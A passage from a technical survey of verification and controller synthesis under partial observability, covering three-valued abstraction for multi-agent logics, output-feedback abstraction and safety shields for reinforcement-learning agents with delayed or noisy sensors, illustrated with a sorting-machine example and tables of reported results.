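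The merging works for any POMDP, but the correctness argument for the refinements relies on the motion-planning setting, where the robot always knows its own position and knows how the cleaner chooses its moves.

### Answers of true, false and undefined

When several agents must cooperate in a finite game, and each observes something different and remembers everything it observes, no algorithm can decide in general whether they have a joint strategy, whereas for a single controller the subset construction always gives an answer. *An Abstraction-refinement Framework for Verifying Strategic Properties in Multi-agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Ferrando and Malvone, 2022) therefore uses a procedure that may answer "true", "false" or "undefined". The procedure checks formulas of alternating-time temporal logic, which express that a group of agents, called a coalition, can bring something about.

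The procedure merges two states if some member of the coalition cannot tell them apart, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. For example, if the first agent cannot tell states 1 and 2 apart, and the second cannot tell states 2 and 3 apart, all three end up in one abstract state. The resulting game has perfect information. As in Dimitrova's abstraction, a may move is possible from at least one of the merged states, and a must move is possible from all of them. A condition that holds in only some of the merged states counts as undefined.

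To establish "true", the procedure restricts the coalition to must moves and gives its opponents all the may moves. To establish "false", it does the reverse. Both answers also hold in the original model. If the answer is "true", the coalition's strategy treats all merged states alike, so each agent acts the same way in any two states it cannot tell apart. If the answer is "false", the coalition fails even with extra choices and restricted opponents.

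If the answer is "undefined", the procedure looks for an abstract state that caused this, called a failure state, and tries to split it. The procedure may separate two of the merged states only if the coalition's own earlier actions determine which of them the play reaches.

Belardinelli and colleagues demonstrate this with two trains and a controller at a junction. All three choose left or right, and a train can cross if its choice matches the controller's. The first train cannot see what the second one chose, and the controller confuses the two outcomes in which only the first train matches its choice. The formula to check is whether the first train and the controller can agree on left and then complete the crossing before they return to the start. In four of the model's eight states, these two have made the same choice:

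- State 1: everyone chose left.
- State 2: the first train and the controller chose left, and the second train chose right.
- State 3: the first train and the controller chose right, and the second train chose left.
- State 4: everyone chose right.

The first train cannot distinguish state 1 from state 2 or state 3 from state 4, and the controller cannot distinguish state 2 from state 3. These overlapping pairs link all four states, so they are merged into one. "The first train and the controller agreed on left" holds in only two of the four, so it is undefined in the merged state, and so is the whole formula. The procedure then splits the merged state between states 2 and 3, because the agents reach one by choosing left and the other by choosing right. After this single split, the formula evaluates to "true".

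For a larger test, Belardinelli and colleagues generated 7,000 models, 1,000 for each of seven sizes. They built each one by randomly adding states and moves to the train model, because most completely random models needed no refinement. The running time grew roughly with the square of the number of states. They don't report how many answers remained undefined.

They also compared their tool with an earlier method that limits the agents' memory instead of their information. They tested whether voters can avoid punishment by a coercer, and the answer was "false". The abstraction took between 135 and 144 seconds with two voters and about an hour with three, because the tool lists every state explicitly. The memory-limited method was often much faster, taking 2.8 seconds in the easiest case. But when the coercer waited ten steps before deciding, that method exceeded the two-hour limit at every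 memory bound they tried. The abstraction needed no refinement in this test, so the comparison does not measure the splitting step.

The procedure is sound, because its "true" and "false" answers are always correct, but it is incomplete, because it returns "undefined" when no further split is possible. For formulas of the basic logic, it runs in polynomial time in the number of states. This logic can express safety games with a single controller, and no polynomial-time algorithm solves all of these, so the procedure must leave some of them undecided.

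For example, it would leave the sorting machine undecided. At a middle reading, each box may lead to an error, so the answer is not "true", but neither box leads to an error for every possible item, so the answer is not "false". Because the error state is visible, no condition on any path is undefined, and the search for a failure state ends at the start of the game. The start represents a single original state, so the procedure has nothing to split and returns "undefined", even though one bit of memory is enough to win the game.

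The method also requires every formula to concern one fixed coalition. *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (2023) applies three-valued abstraction to strategy logic, a more expressive language whose formulas can refer to individual strategies.

### Grouping histories by what can still happen

Knowledge sets sometimes record distinctions that never matter. In the earlier example of a hidden counter, the subset construction kept producing new knowledge sets without end. If the counter never affects anything the controller observes, these sets all lead to the same future observations, and one abstract state could represent them.

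*On Abstraction-Based Controller Design With Output Feedback* (Majumdar, Ozay and Schmuck, 2020) builds abstractions on this idea for plants with infinitely many states but finitely many inputs and outputs. In its example, a controller opens and closes the inlet valve of a water tank with six level sensors. The controller observes which sensors touch water and whether the outlet is open, but not the exact water level. Its task might be to keep the level between the second-lowest and highest sensors.

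A hidden state determines what can happen next, but the controller doesn't know the hidden state. Majumdar and colleagues therefore relate each abstract state to observed histories of inputs and outputs. The abstraction is sound if three conditions hold:

- Every initial observation corresponds to an initial abstract state.
- Whenever an input and the output that follows can extend a history, the abstraction has a matching move.
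- Related histories and abstract states have the same latest output.

The abstraction then contains every finite history that the plant can produce, and perhaps others, so a controller that handles every history in the abstraction also handles the plant.

The subset construction satisfies these conditions, but it may never terminate. One of the paper's examples outputs A once, then B for one or more steps, and then possibly A forever. Three abstract states can reproduce this behaviour, but the subset construction creates a new knowledge set for every B. Another standard algorithm works backwards and splits groups of states whose future outputs differ. It can also run forever, because it may separate states that no observed history separates.

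The paper's algorithm, KAM, alternates between the two directions. For every history it explores, it stores the knowledge set and a larger group of states that have so far seemed to share the same future. If the next outputs show that the group is too large, the algorithm splits off the states that behave like the knowledge set. This requires only predecessors and intersections, so the algorithm can work with convex polyhedra throughout if the plant has linear dynamics.

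For example, after size 1 and a middle reading, the sorting machine's knowledge set contains the items of type 1 that weigh 4 or 5. The algorithm would first group them with all the other items that give a middle reading. It would then explore choosing box 0 and split this group by type, because only items of type 1 lead to the error. The two knowledge sets with a high reading would stay together. This gives four groups at the decision, which match the four combinations of type and weight band that Dimitrova's loop finds.

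Unlike Dimitrova's loop, KAM doesn't use the safety requirement to decide what to refine, so it may refine behaviour that has no bearing on the errors. But the designer can stop it at any point and get a sound abstraction. Majumdar and colleagues propose solving the abstract game after some rounds and continuing only if the controller loses. This procedure will eventually find a controller if there is a suitable finite abstraction in which the controller wins; otherwise, it may run forever. In general, no algorithm can recognise when the abstraction already captures everything the controller could observe, so after a loss the designer may not know that more refinement would change nothing.

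The specification in this method can mention only inputs and outputs, so errors have to be visible. *Abstraction-Based Output-Feedback Control with State-Based Specifications* (Schmuck, 2021) removes this restriction. Its method first computes a finite abstraction with existing techniques, then looks for a controller by bounded synthesis, which searches for solutions up to a given size.

### What a negative answer means

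In the table, "either" means that the controller may really lose or that the approximation may be too coarse.

| Method | Negative answer | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Dimitrova and Finkbeiner | The solver confirms a counterexample tree | A real loss |
| Kalyon and colleagues | The controller excludes every initial state or blocks the plant | Either, or the controller needs more memory |
| Winterer and colleagues | The guaranteed probability is too low | Either, but a real loss if the upper bound is too low as well |
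| Belardinelli and colleagues | "False" | A real loss |
| Belardinelli and colleagues | "Undefined" | Either |
| Majumdar and colleagues | The controller loses the current abstract game | Either |

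## Shields for agents with partial or noisy sensing

A solved safety game can also protect a system whose controller, called the agent, nobody has proved safe. The agent might be a driving program that learned by trial and error and performs well most of the time. A shield sits between the agent and the system and blocks or replaces any action that could lead to an error. The agent makes all other decisions, so it can pursue aims outside the safety game, such as speed or low fuel use. If the sensors show only part of the state, the shield has to use knowledge sets to decide which actions are safe.

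### From one strategy to a set of permitted actions

A strategy needs only one action for each knowledge set, whereas a shield should leave the agent as many as possible. Let W be the collection of winning knowledge sets. When the knowledge set is s, the shield permits an action a if, for every observation o, Post_a(s) ∩ γ(o) is empty or belongs to W. At run time, the shield works like this:

1. Start with the initial states that fit the first reading.
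2. When the agent is to move, find the permitted actions.
3. Either let the agent choose among them, or let it choose freely and replace a forbidden choice with a permitted one.
4. After every action and every reading, replace the knowledge set with the successors that fit the reading.

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of actions, and a post-shield corrects the agent's choice. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) develops both kinds for agents whose readings arrive late.

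Every set in W has at least one permitted action, because a winning strategy must choose an action there. If W contains all the winning sets, the shield blocks no more than it has to, because after any blocked action some reading could leave the agent with a knowledge set from which no strategy is certain to avoid an error.

Most of the computation happens before the agent starts. At run time, the shield updates a single knowledge set. If the designer has stored the maximal winning sets, the shield then only has to check whether one of them contains the updated set.

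In the sorting machine, only one box is right for each of the five knowledge sets, so a shield would leave the agent no choice. Suppose the agent can also put any item in a tray for a person to sort, which is always safe but slow. The shield now permits two actions at every decision, the right box and the tray. For example, after size 1 and a middle reading, the knowledge set is {(1, 4), (1, 5)}, so the shield blocks box 0 and permits box 1 and the tray.

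### Why a shield from an abstract game blocks harmless actions

A shield can also come from an abstract game and track the current abstract state. This is safe because a controller that can win the abstract game can also win the original. But the abstract game can give the controller less information than it really has and the environment more power than it really has, and either can make a harmless action look dangerous.

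If the first abstract sorting game, which has eight predicates, is given a ninth that separates the tray from the two boxes, the controller wins by sending every item to the tray. Dimitrova's loop would stop here, since it has found a correct controller. But a shield from the same game would block both boxes at every decision, and people would have to sort every item by hand. To produce a useful shield, the loop would have to continue after its first win and examine the actions that the abstract game blocks.

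The tests for false and real losses could show whether the abstraction caused a block. Suppose a designer notices that the shield blocks box 1 after size 1 and a middle reading. The designer can add these two readings to the formula, force the choice of box 1 and use the solver to search for a matching error. None exists, because an item of type 0 with size 1 always gives a low reading. The abstraction therefore caused the block, and the designer should refine the model.

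In the machine without a size sensor, the solver would find a matching error, such as an item of type 0 that weighs 4, so no new predicate can make box 1 safe. A sensor that distinguishes such items from those of type 1 would let the agent use the box, so the designer should improve the sensors. If box 1 were wrong for every item in the knowledge set, neither a new predicate nor a better sensor would help.

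### Computing the winning sets of a POMDP

*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) computes shields for agents in POMDPs, which combine hidden states with random transitions. Whether an agent is certain to stay safe depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities, so the same shield works for all POMDPs with the same possible transitions.

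Junges and colleagues also want the agent to reach a goal with probability 1. An agent that stays in W could still cycle forever without reaching the goal, so they require that from every set in W, some path leads to the goal without leaving W. They also assume that the agent keeps trying every permitted action, as an agent that chooses at random does. The agent then reaches the goal eventually, but there is no limit on how long this may take.

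Their algorithm builds W from simple strategies. In one of their examples, a robot in a maze can't tell three cells apart. It has to go north from two of them and south from the third, so a strategy that depends only on the current observation can't win from all three. The algorithm first finds a simple strategy that wins from two other cells. It adds this strategy to the maze as a shortcut, a new action that counts as a win wherever the strategy wins. From the two cells where it has to go north, the robot can now go north and then take the shortcut. By repeating this step, the algorithm combines simple strategies into strategies with memory.

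The antichain algorithm starts with all the sets that contain no error and removes losing ones, so a designer who stops it early may be left with a set from which the agent cannot avoid an error. The algorithm of Junges and colleagues starts with a small collection of sets and adds only winning ones, so the designer can stop it after any round and still have a safe shield. It may miss winning sets that require more complicated strategies, which makes the shield stricter.

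The tests used robots on small grids. In the largest version of each task, or the first of two where the sizes are similar, the algorithm found approximately these numbers of winning sets:

| Task | States | Possible knowledge sets | Winning sets found | Seconds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rocks: collect a valuable rock and avoid dangerous ones | 816 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 753 |
| Refuel: cross the grid without running out of fuel | 270 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 6 |
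| Evade: escape from a faster robot | 8,108 | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | 4.2 × 10¹¹ | 613 |
| Avoid: keep away from patrols | 13,021 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 745 |
| Intercept: catch a robot before it leaves | 4,705 | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 9.2 × 10⁴ | 116 |
| Obstacle: find the exit of a maze with traps | 65 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 30 |

A single winning strategy takes less time to find. In the Avoid task, the program found one from the starting position in only 40 seconds, but W was about four million times smaller at that point. This smaller W is enough for a controller, but a shield based on it would leave the agent much less freedom.

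Junges and colleagues report that their algorithm found all the winning sets in their benchmarks. They compared it with a method that always finds every winning set, but that method ran out of time or memory on nine of the twelve test instances, so the evidence for those nine is weaker.

### Training an agent behind a shield

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. Without protection, it learns that an action is dangerous by taking it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), Carr, Junges and colleagues put shields of this kind around learning agents in the same six types of task.

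The shield requires a list of the possible moves but not their probabilities. If the list includes moves that cannot happen, the shield still prevents every error, for the same reason that an abstract game may give the environment extra moves. If the list omits a move that can happen, this guarantee no longer holds. The second guarantee, that the agent eventually reaches its goal, requires the list to be exact.

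Carr and colleagues counted the violations by one learning algorithm, REINFORCE, across 5,000 episodes and averaged them over the six tasks. An episode can have at most one violation. In two of the four settings, they switched the shield off after the first 1,000 episodes, either abruptly or by applying it less and less often.

| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---:|---:|
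| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

The theorem predicts the zeros, because the simulated tasks follow the model used to compute the shield. The zeros don't show whether such a model would fit a real robot. The last row shows that an agent can learn much of the shield's caution, but it no longer has a guarantee.

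An agent can know every position it might be in and still act unsafely. In the Obstacle task, one agent received its full knowledge set as an input but had no shield. At one point, it could have been in either of two columns. It estimated the value of going south at 784, higher than for any other direction, because the move was very good from one column. From the other column, the move risked hitting a trap. The agent went south twice and crashed. A shield would have blocked the move because of the risk from the second column, however unlikely the agent was to be there.

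Shields also sped up learning in most of the tasks, because the agents spent fewer episodes on early crashes. In the Obstacle task, a randomly moving agent crashes after about 12 steps without a shield, but reaches the exit after about 47 steps with one. But a shield does not guide the agent towards its goal. In the Evade task, a random agent reaches the exit in about 1% of episodes without a shield and only 8% with one.

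The Refuel task shows a drawback of ignoring probabilities. The rover's movements are uncertain, so the shield sends it back to a charging station whenever it might otherwise run out of fuel. An unshielded agent did better in very short episodes because it took this risk and often reached the goal in fewer than 13 steps, though it sometimes ran out of fuel. This advantage disappeared in longer episodes, where the shielded agent had time to recharge.

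### Splitting a large model into parts

The number of knowledge sets can grow exponentially, so a single shield for a large model may take too long to compute. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide the model into submodels, such as the four quarters of a grid, and compute a small shield for each. Each submodel also includes the states just outside its border, so its shield can block an exit that leads straight into an error. At run time, each sub-shield tracks the possible states in its own part, and the agent may take only actions that all the sub-shields permit.

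If we split the sorting machine by type, the program has to examine only the 158 single-type sets at the decision, instead of all 4,095. After size 1 and a middle reading, no item of type 0 is possible, so only the sub-shield for type 1 restricts the agent, and it blocks box 0.

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu prove that no permitted action leads to an error if the submodels together cover every state, including all initial ones, and their knowledge sets together make up the full knowledge set. The theorem does not show that a permitted action always exists. For example, without the size sensor and the tray, a middle reading leaves both item types possible. The sub-shield for type 0 permits only box 0 and the one for type 1 permits only box 1, so the agent has no permitted action. A shield for the whole model would block any earlier action that could lead to such a dead end. Sub-shields may permit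 that earlier action because the agent can win in each submodel separately.

The time savings are large. These are some of the results:

| Task | States in the whole model | Seconds for one shield | Seconds for the sub-shields |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Obstacle, 10 × 10 | 101 | 598 | 55 |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 | 401 | over 100,000 | 1,605 |
| Refuel, 10 × 10 | 1,201 | 816 | 150 |
| Evade, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 | 213 |
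| Intercept, 10 × 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 | 450 |
| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | over 100,000 | 4,601 |

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu claim that their method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than other methods, but the state counts in their table support a smaller factor. The largest Intercept task has about five times as many states as the largest one the program could solve with a single shield, and the gains are smaller for the other tasks where the table gives both numbers.

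Agents with sub-shields committed no violations either. During learning, they reached the goal in 75% of episodes, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield. After learning, both reached it in 95%. The violation counts for the unshielded agents, 3,153 and 1,023, are identical to those Carr and colleagues reported for a different selection of tasks, so they are probably not new measurements.

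In these tests, people chose how to split each model. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu suggest that a program could instead look for groups of states with few moves between them. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) also splits winning regions into factors for large POMDPs, but uses them to protect a planner that chooses actions while the agent is running.

### Readings that arrive late

A sensor reading can be correct but out of date. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, compute shields for readings that arrive up to δ steps late. The shield stores the last state it received and the δ actions the agent chose since then. These determine the current knowledge set, which contains every state the environment could now be in.

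In one driving test, a step takes half a second and a pedestrian can move 1 metre per step. With a delay of three steps, the pedestrian may be up to 3 metres from the last reported position. An action is safe only if it is safe for every position within that distance.

This form of hidden information is easier to handle than the general form because the uncertainty covers only the last δ steps. The program first solves the game without delay, then adds one step of delay at a time. At each stage, it deletes the states from which the agent loses, since a longer delay cannot help the agent. The worst-case time still grows exponentially with δ. For a pedestrian crossing, the program needed 0.8 seconds without delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps.

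A post-shield also needs a rule for choosing which safe action to substitute for a dangerous one. Cano Córdoba and colleagues compared two such rules. One favours states many steps from the nearest unsafe state, and the other favours states in which the agent could tolerate a long delay. Since the current state is unknown, each rule averages over the knowledge set. This average affects only the choice among safe actions, so it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

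They measured the cost of delay with a robot that collects treasures on a grid while a child chases it. The robot must never collide with the child. The table gives averages over 100 runs of 2,000 steps, using the first rule:

| Delay in steps | Treasures collected | Interventions by the shield |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 |

A delay of three steps thus cost the robot more than a third of its score. The other rule gave almost the same results.

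The driving tests used a deliberately reckless driving program in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. The shields prevented all collisions in the scenarios tested. With longer delays, they braked earlier, and they often released the brake again because the other car had not made the worst possible move.

### Cameras and neural networks

Many agents get their information from a neural network that interprets camera images. Such a network can occasionally give almost any answer for any image, which makes knowledge sets nearly useless. Suppose a camera replaces both sensors of the sorting machine and a network reports the type of each item. If either report is possible for either type, the knowledge set contains all twelve items after every report, so the shield permits only the tray, even if the network is wrong only once in a million items.

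In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) consider the shields of Carr and colleagues sound but sometimes too cautious to be usable. Their own shield uses probabilities. They assume that the designer knows how the system moves, and they estimate from labelled examples how often the network gives each answer in each state. Because the examples are limited, they calculate an interval for each rate instead of a single number.

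The shield then works as follows.

1. Start from an ordinary shield for an agent that sees everything. It gives the set Ω(s) of safe actions for every true state s.
2. Track the belief b, which gives the probability b(s) of each state s after the actions and readings so far. Since the error rates are known only as intervals, there is a whole set of possible beliefs.
3. For an action a and a belief b, add up b(s) over all states s for which Ω(s) contains a. The result is the probability that a is safe.
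4. Permit a if this probability is at least β for every possible belief, where β is a threshold that the designer sets.

Suppose the camera's error rate is between 1% and 5% for either type, and both types are equally common. After a report of type 0, the probability that the item is type 0 lies between 0.95 and 0.99. With β = 0.9, the shield permits box 0. If only one item in ten is type 0, the lower limit falls to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or about 0.68, and the shield blocks box 0 after the same report.

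The exact set of beliefs is too complicated to compute, so Scarbro and Mangal use linear programming to find a simpler set that contains it. As with abstract games, using the larger set can only make the shield stricter. They tested the method on four tasks, including steering an aircraft along a runway centreline using a camera. The version with a guarantee was practical for the smaller models but not for the largest. A faster version examines only a sample of the possible beliefs and has no guarantee.

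Starting from Ω saves computation, but Ω lists the actions that are safe if the agent sees everything from then on. The shield can therefore permit an action that leads to two equally likely states that look alike but need different actions, and then block both of these actions. A shield based on winning knowledge sets would block the earlier action.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses labelled examples to make the network report a set of states instead of a single one. The set contains the true state with a probability that the designer chooses. The shield then restricts the agent's actions according to all the states in the set. The guarantee applies to single steps. If the probability is 95% and misses are independent, the chance that 100 consecutive sets all contain the true state is about 0.6%. A miss does not always cause an error, so the paper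 measures the system's overall safety separately, by model checking.

Scarbro and Mangal point out that this kind of guarantee can also fail when the agent's behaviour changes, because the agent then visits states that differ from those in the examples. Their intervals avoid this problem by treating each state separately. But in both methods, the examples have to resemble the images the agent will see in use. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), also uses intervals and gives a high-confidence guarantee, but the unknown probabilities are those of the system's moves rather than its sensor readings.

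Supporters of knowledge sets answer the charge of excessive caution in two ways. First, they argue that small risks add up. An agent that accepts an independent 1% risk of error 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one error. Second, they argue that probabilities require further assumptions. Suppose the camera reports type 0 twice for the same item. If the errors are independent and both types are equally common, the second report raises the lower limit from 0.95 to 0.997. But if a scratch on the item caused the network to misclassify it the first time, it will probably do so again, and the second report adds almost nothing. A POMDP assumes that errors are independent given the state, so the state would have to include the scratch, whereas the safety game does not need this assumption.

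Neither answer helps if every state can produce every reading. The designer then has to accept a probabilistic guarantee, add a more reliable sensor or leave most decisions to a safe fallback such as the tray.

### When a reading breaks the rules of the model

Every guarantee in this section depends on an assumption about the sensors:

| Shield | Guarantee against errors | Assumption about sensing |
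|---|---|---|
| Junges and colleagues; Carr and colleagues | Certain | No reading occurs in a state where the model excludes it |
| Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu | Certain | The same |
| Cano Córdoba and colleagues | Certain | Readings are correct and at most δ steps late |
| *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* | Probabilistic, for single steps | The examples are representative of the images in use |
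| Scarbro and Mangal | Probabilistic, for a limited number of steps | The true error rates lie within the estimated intervals |

If the assumption fails, a shield can be worse than no shield. Suppose an item of type 1 that weighs 4 arrives at the sorting machine. The first sensor correctly reports size 1, but a faulty scale gives a low reading instead of a middle one. The knowledge set becomes {(0, 1), (0, 2)}, which does not contain the real item. The shield now permits box 0 and blocks box 1. If the agent has its own camera and correctly chooses box 1, a post-shield may replace that choice with box 0 and cause the error.

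The shield can detect a fault only when a reading contradicts earlier ones. If the scale gives a low reading after a reported size of 2, no item fits both reports and the knowledge set is empty. The shield can then raise an alarm and use the tray. It can't detect the fault in the previous example because those readings were consistent with each other.

The model of the system's moves can fail in the same way. In the pedestrian tests of Cano Córdoba and colleagues, the car sometimes reached a state for which the shield had no safe action, which should be impossible under a winning strategy. They attribute this to the rounding of positions and speeds in the model, even though they had overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking power as a precaution. No violation followed, but the proof no longer guaranteed safety in those states.

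More testing can't fully remove the problem, because it can't show that a reading is impossible. If a network makes no mistakes on 300 labelled images, the 95% upper confidence limit for its error rate is about 1%. With no mistakes on three million images, the limit is about one in a million, still not zero. A guarantee that holds with certainty therefore has to rest on something other than test data, such as the physical design of the sensor.

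The designer can also widen the error bounds in the model, but this makes the shield stricter. Suppose the scale may be wrong by one unit before it sorts the weight into low, middle or high. An item of type 0 that weighs 2 can then give a middle reading after size 1, as can an item of type 1 that weighs 4. After size 2, an item of type 0 that weighs 5 can give a high reading, as can the heavy items of type 1. Six combinations of size and reading are now possible. For size 1 with a middle reading and size 2 with a high reading, the shield has to block both boxes and permit only the tray, without which the controller would lose the game.
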